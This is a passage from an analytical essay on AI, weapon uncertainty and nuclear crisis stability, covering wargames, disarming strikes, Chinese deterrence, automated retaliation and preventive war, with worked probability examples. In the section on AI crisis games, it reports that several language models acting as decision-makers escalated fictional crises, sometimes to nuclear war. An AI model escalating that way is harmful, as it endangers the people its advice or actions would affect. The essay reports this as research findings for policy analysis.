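AI may also shorten the time leaders have to decide. Johnson's *Revisiting the stability-instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* describes fictional conflicts in the Taiwan Strait in which the speed and complexity of AI-enabled weapons reduce human control and could lead the United States and China into an unintended nuclear exchange. Such scenarios can show how a war might start, but not how likely it is. Researchers at the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law add that opposing AI systems might react to each other faster than people can intervene, and that commanders short of time may defer to their machines.

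The value of time is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that on a given night in a crisis, a government thinks there is a 2% chance of attack. Its warning system detects 90% of attacks but also gives a false alarm on 5% of quiet nights. If the alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is:

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 27%

The government waits after the alarm if its threshold for striking is 30%, but strikes if doubt about the rival's weapon has lowered that threshold to 17%.

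With another hour, the government could check a separate, equally accurate system. If that system also gave an alarm, the chance of a real attack would rise to 87%. If it gave no alarm, which would happen almost three times in four, the chance would fall to 4%, low enough to wait under any of the thresholds above. A weapon too fast to allow the second check forces the government to decide based on the 27% chance.

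Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, recalls that in 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, relied on his own judgement and reported a malfunction. Horowitz expects people to trust new technology too much at first, when its reputation exceeds its performance, and sometimes too little afterwards. An officer in Petrov's position might therefore be less willing to overrule a much-praised AI system.

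But Horowitz also thinks the risks could make leaders more careful about where they use AI, and says there isn't yet enough evidence to tell. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, is more optimistic. It argues that an algorithm trained on past crises would usually treat war as improbable, because wars are rare. This would reduce false alarms, but Schelling's analysis of warning systems suggests that a higher standard for sounding the alarm also means missing more real attacks, unless the system gets better evidence.

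### What players did with a cyber weapon

The best experiment on these pressures is the wargame in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), which had 580 players in 115 teams. They played online and at sites including universities, military colleges and a nuclear weapons laboratory. About 71% of the players were American, and 56% had at least fifteen years of professional experience, though only 15% called themselves cyber experts and 16% nuclear experts.

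Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a country in a dispute with an equally strong, nuclear-armed neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. The teams wrote a response to each scenario, choosing from sixteen kinds of action. They did not play against a live opponent and never saw the results of their decisions.

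A cyber "exploit" was a way to break into the other side's nuclear command system and prevent a launch. The researchers varied whether a team had an exploit against its neighbour and whether the neighbour had one against the team, so some teams faced both conditions, some only one, and some neither. The descriptions of the two exploits were almost identical. Each had a high probability of success, but its effect would last for an unknown time.

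Teams with a vulnerability but no exploit were among the most restrained, though they should have been the most aggressive if fear of a rival's weapon leads to first strikes. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 21% of the teams with only an exploit used them, compared with 11% of those with both an exploit and a vulnerability and none of those without an exploit.

Nuclear alerts showed a similar pattern. In the first scenario, 41% of the exploit-only teams and 38% of the teams with both put their nuclear forces on alert, compared with 28% each for the vulnerable-only teams and the teams with neither. In the second, almost 90% of the teams with exploits did so, and the vulnerable-only teams were the least likely to.

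The vulnerable players' explanations fit the threshold rule better than this result first suggests. They doubted that their own nuclear weapons would work, and one said the team "thought NC3 might be compromised", referring to the nuclear command system. The rival's cyber weapon had therefore raised their expected losses from striking first as well as from being struck. Holding an exploit lowered a team's expected losses from striking first, because the team expected it to stop the neighbour from retaliating.

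The exploit also encouraged attacks with other weapons. Schneider and colleagues found 43 teams whose written plans for the second scenario described attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the exploit alone, nineteen combined it with other attacks such as air strikes, and only four did not use it. Some vulnerable teams took a different risk by giving lower-ranking officers or automated systems the power to launch.

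Schneider and colleagues attribute much of this to overconfidence. Players trusted their own exploit more than they feared the neighbour's, although the two were described in nearly the same way. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams that had only an exploit used their cyber weapon, as did 92% of the teams that were also vulnerable. Uncertainty about a weapon can make leaders cautious only if they themselves doubt that it will work.

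However, using a weapon that is very likely to work isn't necessarily overconfident. The teams that had no exploit provide better evidence of overconfidence. A little over 30% of them still included one in their plans for the second scenario, with no information about whether such an attack would work.

The exploit teams may also have felt pressed for time, since they did not know how long their access would last. Schneider and colleagues connect this with a problem described by the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, in which a state must use a cyber advantage before it disappears. Many AI-enabled weapons could create the same pressure. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, expects their performance to be highly uncertain at first and their advantages to be short-lived, because rivals will copy or counter them.

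The figures for nuclear use rest on few cases. If the researchers divided the 115 teams evenly, 21% of one group is about six teams. The finding that fear of a cyber weapon did not cause nuclear first strikes is stronger, because the researchers deliberately made the vulnerability worse than a real one would probably be. But they told players how likely the attack was to work, and a weapon whose strength is completely unknown could have a different effect.

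### Crisis games about AI

The CSIS study is closer to the case of an unknown AI capability. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience played a country defending an ally against a nuclear rival. All of them received the same account of the crisis and the military balance. One group also knew how far the rival had built AI into its armed forces and government, while the other knew only that the rival had AI.

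The two groups rated the risk of nuclear escalation about equally, and at the start of the crisis their choices were equally forceful on average. But the players who didn't know the rival's AI capabilities probed more. They chose moderately forceful steps 60% of the time, compared with 36% in the other group, and made fewer of the mildest moves. After the rival launched large conventional strikes, they also hit back harder, though without nuclear weapons. CSIS reports that they wanted to make up for what they didn't know.

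This appears to be the opposite of what Schneider and colleagues found because the two games created different doubts. A team with a vulnerable command system had reason to doubt its own weapons, whereas the CSIS players were unsure only about the rival's. Players in both games moved in the direction the threshold rule predicts. With 29 players, this evidence is only suggestive. The CSIS players also struck hardest after the rival had already attacked, so they were not choosing whether to start a war.

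Schneider went on to run games about AI and escalation at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, where she directs the wargaming programme. According to *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a journalist's account of playing in a simulated conflict, she has run these games for several years. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, 2024) describes a related experiment that put 107 national security experts through a simulated crisis and compared their decisions with those of language models.

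In other games, language models made the decisions themselves. According to OODA Loop's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta faced fictional crises resembling Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's threat to Taiwan. Almost all of them tended to escalate, in some cases to nuclear war, and Schneider could not explain why. "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay," she said, referring to an American general known for his readiness to use nuclear weapons.

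These models, which included GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, are now several generations old, and other games have gone differently. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a simulated Taiwan crisis in which the human team repeatedly escalated while the AI team played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected their AI players to escalate, but two nuclear-armed states with a bitter border dispute went several turns without a war. League and Dawson conclude that nobody yet knows what makes AI players escalate. A government that relied on such a system for advice in a crisis would add another uncertainty like the one about weapons, because neither it nor its rival could predict the advice.

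Games can reveal reasoning that their designers did not expect, such as the vulnerable teams' doubts about their own weapons. They can also show whether a particular fact affects players' choices, if designers change that fact and keep the rest the same. But they can't show how often a real crisis would end in war, because players don't face the real consequences of their decisions. Games about AI pose a further difficulty because designers have to imitate future systems whose details are secret, as the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) points out.

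### How rare preemptive wars have been

The pressure to strike first may seldom cause a war by itself. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three preemptive wars since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Even in these cases, the attackers had other motives besides the fear of imminent attack.

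*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* estimates that 29% of the 79 major wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars were preemptive or preventive. This is much higher than Reiter's figure, but the two are compatible because this one also counts preventive wars.

Bargaining theory offers one explanation of why preemptive wars are rare. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* explains that an advantage from striking first causes a war by itself only if it outweighs the losses from fighting, which it rarely does. In the earlier dispute over 100, both sides would accept any settlement giving A between 45 and 65. If attacking first raises either side's chance of winning by 0.05, A demands at least 50 and B concedes at most 60, so they can still settle. The range of acceptable settlements disappears only when the advantage reaches 0.10.

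A smaller first-strike advantage can still contribute to a war. With no such advantage, A and B could disagree by up to 0.20 about A's chance of winning and still reach a settlement. With an advantage of 0.05 for the attacker, a disagreement of more than 0.10 prevents a settlement. An AI-enabled weapon that favors surprise attacks and whose strength is hard to measure would therefore narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept and make such disagreements more likely. Historians might not classify the resulting war as preemptive, even though the first-strike advantage contributed to it.

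Leaders also avoid striking first because they don't want the blame. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's chief of staff asked for permission to bomb Syria before the Arab attack he expected that day. Golda Meir was nearly certain that an attack was coming, but she refused because she thought Israel would need American help and might not get it if it appeared to have started the war. By the threshold rule, she must also have believed that Israel could withstand the first blow.

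A cyber attack might seem to let a state strike first without being blamed. Many players in Schneider's experiment chose to attack the neighbour's nuclear command system because they thought the operation would be covert and less likely to escalate, although their instructions warned that the neighbour might eventually identify them. Fear of blame may be one reason preemptive wars have been rare, and leaders who expect to stay hidden would not have that reason to hold back.

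## Whether an untested weapon could disarm a nuclear power

A government has the most to gain and the most to lose from striking first when its opponent has nuclear weapons. A successful disarming strike would leave the opponent unable to retaliate, but a failed one could lead to the destruction of the attacker's own cities. No state has tried to destroy another's whole nuclear arsenal. AI might eventually make this kind of strike possible, and well before then, governments may start to doubt that their nuclear weapons would survive an attack.

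### What a disarming strike requires

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six things an attacker would have to achieve together. It would have to prevent launch on warning, in which the defender fires its missiles as soon as it detects an attack. It would have to sink every missile submarine within minutes and destroy every mobile launcher, the heavy trucks from which China and Russia can fire missiles. It would also have to destroy the fixed silos, each of which takes almost a direct hit. Its missile defences would have to stop any surviving missiles. The attacker's leaders would have to overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons, knowing that even a perfect strike might kill tens of millions of people with fallout.

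Even an imperfect strike could reduce the damage from retaliation, which is a goal strategists call damage limitation. Whether the United States wants the ability to do this against China is a source of tension between the two countries. Glaser and Fetter (2016) quote Chinese experts who distrusted Washington because it would not say whether it accepted mutual vulnerability, the condition in which each country can devastate the other no matter who strikes first. Talmadge (2019), in *The US-China Nuclear Relationship*, wrote that Washington had long resisted acknowledging mutual vulnerability.

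For years, the standard evidence that mobile launchers are hard to destroy came from the 1991 Gulf War, when American pilots struggled to find Iraq's Scud missiles. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* points to more successful attacks in 2025. Israel claims to have destroyed 120 missile launchers, a third of Iran's total, after years of spying and smuggling drones into the country. Ukraine hid drones in cargo trucks inside Russia and hit about 40 aircraft. Some experts think the attack damaged or destroyed up to 70% of Russia's working strategic bombers.

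Neither the attack on Iran nor Ukraine's attack on Russia would have succeeded as a disarming strike. Two thirds of Iran's launchers survived, and Ukraine did not attack Russia's nuclear missiles or submarines.

### How AI might help the attacker

Pimpale thinks high costs have protected nuclear arsenals more than physical limits have, and expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford several enormous projects at once. Radar satellites would look for the wakes that moving submarines sometimes leave on the surface, and satellites with lasers would search the top 200 metres of the sea in clear weather. Satellites would reveal a submarine's position only briefly, so underwater drones would have to follow it. The radar satellites would also look for mobile launchers, and tens of thousands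 of interceptors would be kept in orbit to stop any missiles that escaped.

AI could also find flaws in the defender's warning system and use them to delay or confuse it. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this might reduce the death toll to tens of thousands and weaken the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of countering it. A country can't afford to defend itself against a large arsenal of $1 million missiles if the interceptor that stops each one costs $10 million, but it can if the interceptor costs $100,000. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, as evidence that AI could cut costs this much. They spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and another 21% or 22% on administration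 and sales, and AI could do much of this work.

On these figures, the saving would probably be smaller than he needs. The companies spend the remaining 31% to 51% on production, including materials and welding. If AI did everything else for free, a $10 million interceptor would still cost between $3 million and $5 million, several times the price of the missile. A tenfold saving would only bring the interceptor down to the missile's price, and his $100,000 interceptor requires a hundredfold saving. Pimpale expects production to become cheaper too, since much of the price of specialised parts pays for testing and design. But he assumes that the defender's costs stay the same, so the attacker's lead in AI would have to last for years.

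Finding the launchers is a separate problem. Li and Wu (2024), in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China*, explain how a satellite could track them. Radar waves that bounce off a moving truck return at a slightly different frequency, so a computer can pick the truck out from the still ground around it. Designs from around 2000 called for about twenty satellites, each able to follow a launcher for more than ten minutes before the next took over. The United States had not managed to deploy such a system when Li and Wu wrote. The method also can't pick out a launcher that has stopped.

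Horowitz adds that an attacker that finds the launchers still has to hit them. It must track them all at once and send their positions to its missiles, and the launchers may have moved by the time the missiles arrive. Underwater drones carry little power and have trouble communicating, so following a submarine in real time would be hard. Horowitz accepts that the danger would grow if AI, batteries and communications all improved faster than most experts expect.

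### What shared doubt does to the odds

Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 0.95 chance of destroying each one. If the outcome for one launcher doesn't affect the others, the attacker's chance of destroying all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. On average, five launchers survive, and the attacker can be almost certain of retaliation.

This independence is plausible for mechanical faults, because a broken motor in one missile doesn't break the motor in the next. It is much less plausible for an AI-enabled weapon that uses the same software to find every launcher. If the software can detect launchers despite the defender's camouflage, it may find them all, but a type of decoy that fools it in one place will probably fool it everywhere.

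Now suppose nobody knows how good the software is. The chance of destroying a launcher is either 0.90 or 1.00, with equal probability, and whichever it is applies to every launcher. The average is still 0.95. The expected number of survivors is also still five, because ten survive on average in the first case and none in the second. But the chance of destroying all of them is now:

0.5 × 0.90^100 + 0.5 × 1.00^100 ≈ 50%

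| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, independently | 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.91 or 0.99, the same for all | 5 | 18% |
| 0.90 or 1.00, the same for all | 5 | 50% |

The middle row shows that the result depends heavily on the possibility that the weapon is perfect. But even a nearly perfect weapon would give the attacker a far better chance than it had when each launcher's survival was independent of the others'.

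The defender's chance of losing its whole force has risen from 1 in 170 to 1 in 2, although the average number of survivors hasn't changed.

The attacker has much less reason to welcome this uncertainty, because it still faces a 50% chance of retaliation. Suppose it would gain G from a perfect strike and lose L if any launcher survived. With a 0.6% chance of success, attacking is worthwhile only if G is at least about 170 times L. With a 50% chance, G only has to be larger than L. But L could be several of the attacker's cities, and hardly anything a government might win is worth that much. The defender may therefore become alarmed long before the attacker is tempted to strike.

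A crisis changes this, because the attacker may expect to lose cities anyway. Suppose it would lose 100 if struck and 50 if surviving launchers retaliated, however many survived. If retaliation is almost certain, the attacker loses about 50 by striking first, so it should strike only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 50%. If retaliation is as likely as not, it loses 25 on average by striking first, and the threshold falls to 25%. The defender can work this out too, which feeds the reciprocal fear that Schelling described.

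The example assumes that neither side knows how well the weapon works. An attacker that secretly knew its weapon was perfect could strike without fearing retaliation, which would be far more dangerous. That knowledge would be hard to acquire, however. If the attacker initially thought success rates of 1.00 and 0.90 equally likely, it would need 44 successful trials in a row to become 99% sure that the true rate was 1.00. It could test the weapon on its own launchers, but the enemy's might be better hidden.

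The attacker can, however, practise finding the enemy's real weapons in peacetime. Li and Wu describe how American attack submarines have waited near rivals' home ports since the Cold War and followed missile submarines out to sea. An attacker that did this successfully for years would know much more than its rival about whether it could find the rival's weapons, but neither country would know whether the attacker could destroy them all at once.

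### Whether the defender could keep up

In a chapter of the 2025 Perry World House collection, Fearon, who developed the bargaining theory of war, argues that even very advanced AI would probably not let a state escape mutual vulnerability. Pimpale reached the opposite conclusion a year later.

A disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps, and the attacker can't rehearse it in full. Better data analysis helps only if the sensors, missiles and people all work as intended. Fearon doesn't see how AI could reliably estimate the chance of success for an event that has never happened. By this reasoning, an attacker in the launcher example wouldn't even know that its odds were 50%.

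The defender also has many ways to respond. Fearon mentions hiding bombers or keeping them in the air, burying spare weapons, and moving missile submarines into large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where hostile navies can't follow. To protect its command network from hackers, a government can disconnect more of it from other networks and use printed tables of random codes. An attack would disable the network only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb delivered by boat or in a smuggler's truck.

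Fearon replies that some limits apply to any intelligence, including the more capable AI a pessimist could imagine to answer each of these points. If a general tosses a coin in private to decide where to attack, no AI can predict the decision before the order goes out. A commander could also choose hiding places for launchers at random.

Fearon draws on Edward Geist, whose 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* examines whether AI could make a disarming strike possible. In Fearon's summary, Geist argues that combining data from many kinds of sensors to find every weapon may be too hard even for a quantum computer. The defender can make the task harder with decoys, probably designed with AI, so AI helps deception at least as much as detection.

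Decoys can protect launchers even from perfectly accurate warheads. If 100 launchers are mixed with 300 decoys that look identical, an attacker with 200 such warheads will hit about half of the launchers and leave about 50. Proofs that a problem is hard for computers often concern its worst cases, so they don't rule out an easy search in practice, and a careless navy might hide its submarines badly enough to allow one. But a disarming strike has to find every weapon, so a defender only needs to make some of them very hard to find.

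Fearon and Pimpale disagree more about time and money than about physics. Fearon shows that a defender has many options, while Pimpale worries that a country with weaker AI couldn't afford them or build them fast enough. Several of Fearon's options are fairly cheap, and the attacker would need several years to launch its satellites and interceptors, while its rival watched. Fearon's argument is therefore the stronger one when the defender has a large, varied arsenal, as Russia and the United States do, but a country with a few dozen weapons of one type has fewer options and less time.

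Fearon also thinks AI could make attackers less confident. When a complex operation goes wrong, officers may not be able to tell whether they made a mistake or an enemy has broken into their systems. He thinks this doubt could be "a mild force for peace" if both sides have it.

However, he accepts that AI could improve a state's chances in a first strike, and that its rival's response could also be dangerous. He considers a planned attack out of the blue unlikely and worries more about mutual fear in an intense crisis. Perry World House's editors add that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right.

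### China's reliance on an attacker's doubt

China has lived with this kind of uncertainty for decades. The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang calls its approach "first strike uncertainty". He explains in *Certainty of Uncertainty* that China doesn't have to be sure of retaliating, as long as no attacker can be confident of destroying all its weapons.

He also asks how much doubt is enough. In 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, the Soviet Union still threatened it with nuclear attack, so a little doubt was evidently not enough. Wu thinks the superpowers began to believe in China's ability to retaliate only after it deployed the DF-3, an intermediate-range missile, in the mid-1970s. China's leaders didn't feel confident until the mid-1980s. China therefore kept worrying for about ten years after its rivals began to take its weapons seriously, as the launcher example would suggest.

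In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modeled nuclear strikes on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. He found China's ability to retaliate "far from assured" and concluded that China sets a very low standard for effective deterrence.

CSIS has since applied Wu's model to China's present forces and to those it might have in 2035. In the model, an American first strike would destroy all of China's present silos. Although China is building 350 new silos, no more than two or three missiles would survive in the silos of 2035. Few mobile launchers would survive a strike in peacetime, but more would if China had already dispersed them. A Chinese force on high alert in the 2030s would keep at most 22 mobile launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads.

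Each of those warheads would be nearly thirty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, so an American president would have to be desperate to accept the risk. CSIS also warns that the United States would use up too many of the warheads it needs to deter Russia. But the model's results depend on the chance of detecting a launcher, which AI might change. Li and Wu say that how well the United States could limit damage to itself depends more on its intelligence about China's weapons than on the number of weapons either side has.

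Missile defence makes the remaining doubt more serious. According to Li and Wu, the United States has between 44 and 64 interceptors to defend its territory. If it fires four at each warhead, it can engage at most 16 warheads. That is a tiny share of China's full arsenal, but more than half of the fewer than 30 warheads that might survive a first strike.

In the launcher example, suppose each of the 100 launchers carries one warhead, and missile defences stop nine out of ten of the warheads that survive. If the chances are independent, each launcher has a 0.5% chance (0.05 × 0.10) of getting its warhead through, and the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation altogether rises from 0.6% to 61%. Real defences might do much worse against decoys, which can be light balloons that look like warheads on radar. Li and Wu worry that American radars in new places, such as South Korea, could see the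 backs of Chinese warheads and tell them apart from the decoys.

### Hiding, building more and launching sooner

A government that doubts its nuclear weapons would survive can try to hide them better. This is usually the safest response, because putting a launcher in a tunnel or making a submarine quieter makes retaliation more certain without increasing the threat to the rival. Hiding weapons does add to opacity, and timing can be a problem. In CSIS's model, China's launchers survive mainly if they leave their bases before the attack, but moving them in a crisis may look like preparation for a Chinese strike.

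Some hiding places would be much more dangerous. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could hide nuclear weapons inside its rival's territory. The state would no longer need missiles that could get past its rival's defences, but the rival would have to fear an explosion without warning. Russia's concern about American missile defences seems to have encouraged it to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that it might be able to leave on the seabed.

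Building more weapons of the same type helps a defender against only some kinds of uncertainty. If the fates of launchers are independent, doubling their number from 100 to 200 reduces the chance of losing them all from 0.6% to about 0.004%. But if the same software either finds every launcher or doesn't, the chance of losing them all stays at 50%. The defender would do better to add a different kind of weapon. If its submarines also had an even chance of surviving, independently of the launchers, the chance of losing both forces would fall to 25%. The two chances might not be independent, however, because the satellites Pimpale describes would look for both launchers and submarines.

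More weapons can also frighten the rival. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that China is on course to increase its arsenal from about 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. Talmadge thought in 2019 that China mostly wanted its arsenal to survive an attack, but found that its improvements were making Washington anxious. This is a security dilemma, in which American efforts to limit damage encourage China to build weapons that alarm the United States.

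A government could also prepare to launch its missiles before an attack arrives. If this worked four times out of five, the chance of a successful disarming strike in the launcher example would fall from 50% to 10%. The government would need no new launchers, but its survival would then depend on never mistaking a false alarm for an attack.

In *China's Military Calls for Putting Its Nuclear Forces on Alert* (2015), the Union of Concerned Scientists reported that China stored its warheads separately from its missiles, but that pressure was growing within its military for launch on warning, which means firing once an incoming attack is detected. Cunningham and Fravel warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015) that American advances could push China towards either this policy or a larger force. CSIS says China still has only three early-warning satellites, and that its silos add little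 to its ability to retaliate unless it can launch the missiles in them before the silos are hit.

Launching sooner is probably the most dangerous of these three responses when AI causes the worry. The same advances that make a government doubt its submarines could also help an enemy interfere with its warning system. Pimpale notes that a submarine missile on a low path can travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, which leaves leaders very little time to check an alarm.

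### Automated retaliation

Finally, a government could arrange for its forces to retaliate without orders from its leaders. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for this purpose. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), once someone had switched the system on, it used sensors for radiation, ground tremors and air pressure to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it could not then reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. Experts still disagree about the details and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

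Such a system could make a crisis safer in one respect. Leaders who are confident that their country will retaliate even if they die have less reason to launch on a doubtful alarm. But the system may mistake something else for an attack, or an enemy may hack it. Developers would also have to train it on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones.

Horowitz argues that a state's confidence in its second-strike force largely determines whether it will take these risks. A state that is sure it can retaliate can keep people in charge of warning and launch, while a vulnerable one, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, has more reason to rely on machines. If so, a rival's unmeasured AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never worked, because the defender could come to believe that it needs dangerous automation.

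The evidence is mixed on whether countries that doubt their ability to retaliate are more willing to give AI a role in nuclear weapons. American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the most important nuclear roles, as Horowitz would expect. But China, whose ability to retaliate is uncertain by Wu's account, agreed with the United States in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, while Russia has made no such promise despite its huge arsenal. Horowitz explains Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons by its weaker conventional forces, which suggests that confidence in retaliation is only part of the explanation. China also gave up little by making its promise, since nobody can easily check whether it complies.

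Automation may attract aggressors as well as frightened defenders. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. That wouldn't stop a computer, so Schwartz and Horowitz expected an automated threat to be more believable, much as a driver in a game of chicken can win by throwing away the steering wheel.

Three experiments in Britain tested this. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO responded with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, President Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected a NATO attack.

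In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, participants who read about the automated threat rated Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points more likely than those who read about the ordinary threat, and an accidental launch about 13 points more likely. Of those who read about the automated threat, 20% strongly opposed a NATO attack, compared with 11% of the other group. In the second experiment, with about 1,060 people, participants were no longer told outright that a computer would make the final decision. They again found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to back down was too small to be statistically significant.

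In the third experiment, 117 members of the British Parliament read both versions. They were about nine percentage points less likely to support a NATO attack when the threat was automated. Yet they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in both cases and did not think automation made an accident significantly more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz write in their August article that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. This describes the public's responses better than the politicians'.

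In the automated version, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that Russia had switched the system on. A real government would rarely be so sure that another country had done this, and might suspect a bluff. The experiments also tested a threat meant to protect an invasion, so they don't show whether automation would deter a disarming strike.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the politicians' answers. The politicians may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters if a machine was involved. Or they may have been less sure of their 39% estimate when a computer was in control, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. If the second explanation is right, uncertainty about a weapon made leaders more cautious, but this benefited the country that had started the war.

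## Attacking a rival before its new capability is ready

A government that fears a rival's next weapon may attack while the rival is still building it, without waiting for a crisis. This is preventive war, and it rests on guesses about whether the rival is building the weapon and what the finished weapon could do.

### How a rival's growth can cause a war

An expected growth in one country's military strength can lead to war even when both sides agree on all the facts. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100 this year and another 100 next year. A has a 0.30 chance of winning a war now, but next year it will finish a weapon that raises its chance to 0.90. Each side loses 10 by fighting, and the winner keeps everything in both years.

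B expects 0.70 × 200 minus 10, or 130, from fighting now. If it waits, the most A can give it this year is the whole 100. Next year A will expect 80 from a war, so it will leave B no more than 20. Waiting therefore gives B at most 120, so it attacks. A would promise to take less next year, but nothing would make it keep that promise once it had the weapon. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

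The growth has to be large and fast for B to attack. If the weapon raised A's chance of winning only to 0.50, A could leave B as much as 60 next year, and B would accept any deal that also gave it at least 70 this year.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro objected in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that this reasoning treats A's growth as something that simply happens. Most large, sudden shifts in power come from military programmes, which governments choose whether to start, so their model begins with that choice.

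Suppose first that B can see everything A does, and that B would rather attack than live with the finished weapon. If A started work, B would attack immediately, and A would have spent money on a programme and ended up in a war without getting the weapon. This threat deters A from starting, so B has no reason to attack.

If B can't easily see whether A is arming, A may hope to finish before B notices. B knows that A might try this, so it can't rule out a programme just because it has found no evidence of one. It may therefore attack without proof, and sometimes A will have had no programme at all. In this account, war happens because B can't see whether A is arming, since A would never begin a build-up that B could see.

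### How much suspicion is enough

Suppose a government would lose 15 by attacking, which would certainly stop the rival's programme, and 60 if the rival finished the programme. The threshold rule for a first strike also applies here, with the chance that the programme exists replacing the chance of an imminent attack. The government does better by attacking if it puts that chance above 15/60, or 25%.

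Now suppose the government starts out thinking that a programme is as likely as not. It looks for one and finds nothing. Its monitoring can miss a real programme, but it never reports one that doesn't exist. If it catches 80% of programmes, the remaining suspicion is:

(0.50 × 0.20) / (0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50) = 17%

If it catches only half, the suspicion is:

(0.50 × 0.50) / (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50) = 33%

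The government waits in the first case and attacks in the second, although it found nothing in either.

The starting suspicion of 50% shouldn't really be treated as fixed, because the rival decides whether to build and can predict how the government will react. Suppose the rival gains 60 if it finishes the programme, loses 10 by attempting it, and loses another 30 if it is attacked. If monitoring catches 80% of programmes, the rival can expect to gain 0.20 × 60, or 12, and to lose 10 + 0.80 × 30, or 34, so it doesn't try. In this example, any monitoring that catches more than about 56% of programmes would deter it.

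If monitoring catches half of all attempts, trying to build the capability would bring the rival a benefit of 30 for an investment of 25, so the rival is tempted. But if it always built, the government would always attack, and building would be pointless. If it never built, the government would stop attacking, and building would be worthwhile again. In the only stable outcome, both sides act unpredictably, with the rival building 40% of the time and the government attacking one time in three when it finds nothing.

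In 100 such cases, the rival would build in 40. The government would catch 20 of these programmes and attack them. It would find nothing in the other 80 cases but still attack in about 27 of them. The rival would be building in about 7 of those 27 cases and innocent in the other 20. The rival would complete about 13 programmes.

| Programmes that monitoring catches | Cost of attacking | How often the rival builds | Chance of an attack | Chance of attacking an innocent rival |
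|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15 | Never | None | None |
| 50% | 15 | 40% | 47% | 20% |
| 50% | 6 | 18% | 39% | 27% |

The last row shows a less obvious result from Debs and Monteiro. If the government would lose less by attacking, it attacks on weaker suspicion, so the rival builds less often. There are fewer attacks overall, but more of them hit a country that was building nothing.

Real governments don't decide by rolling dice. The percentages are better read as each side's doubt about what the other will do.

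### The unlikely outcome that decides the matter

The figure of 60 may itself be an average of very different outcomes. For example, a government may think a rival's AI programme has a 90% chance of causing it a loss of only 10, and a 10% chance of causing it a loss of 510 because the rival would become dominant. The average is 0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × 510, or 60, and the unlikely outcome accounts for 51 of it.

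If the government ruled out dominance, its expected loss would be 10. Attacking would then cause a greater loss than it could prevent, so the government would leave even a confirmed programme alone. If it thought the chance of dominance was 20%, the expected loss would be 110, and it would attack once it thought there was about a 14% chance that the programme existed. With these numbers, the decision depends on how likely the government thinks dominance is, although dominance has never happened before.

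The rival knows whether its programme exists and can hide it, but both sides may be ignorant of what the finished programme could do. Better spies or inspectors would therefore help establish whether the programme exists, but perhaps not how capable it would be.

Vice President Dick Cheney applied an extreme version of this reasoning after the attacks of September 2001. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. If attacking means a loss of 15, a threshold of 1% implies that the threat, if real, would mean a loss of 1,500. The destruction of an American city might well be a loss that large, but the same reasoning would justify attacking a great many countries.

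### Iraq in 2003

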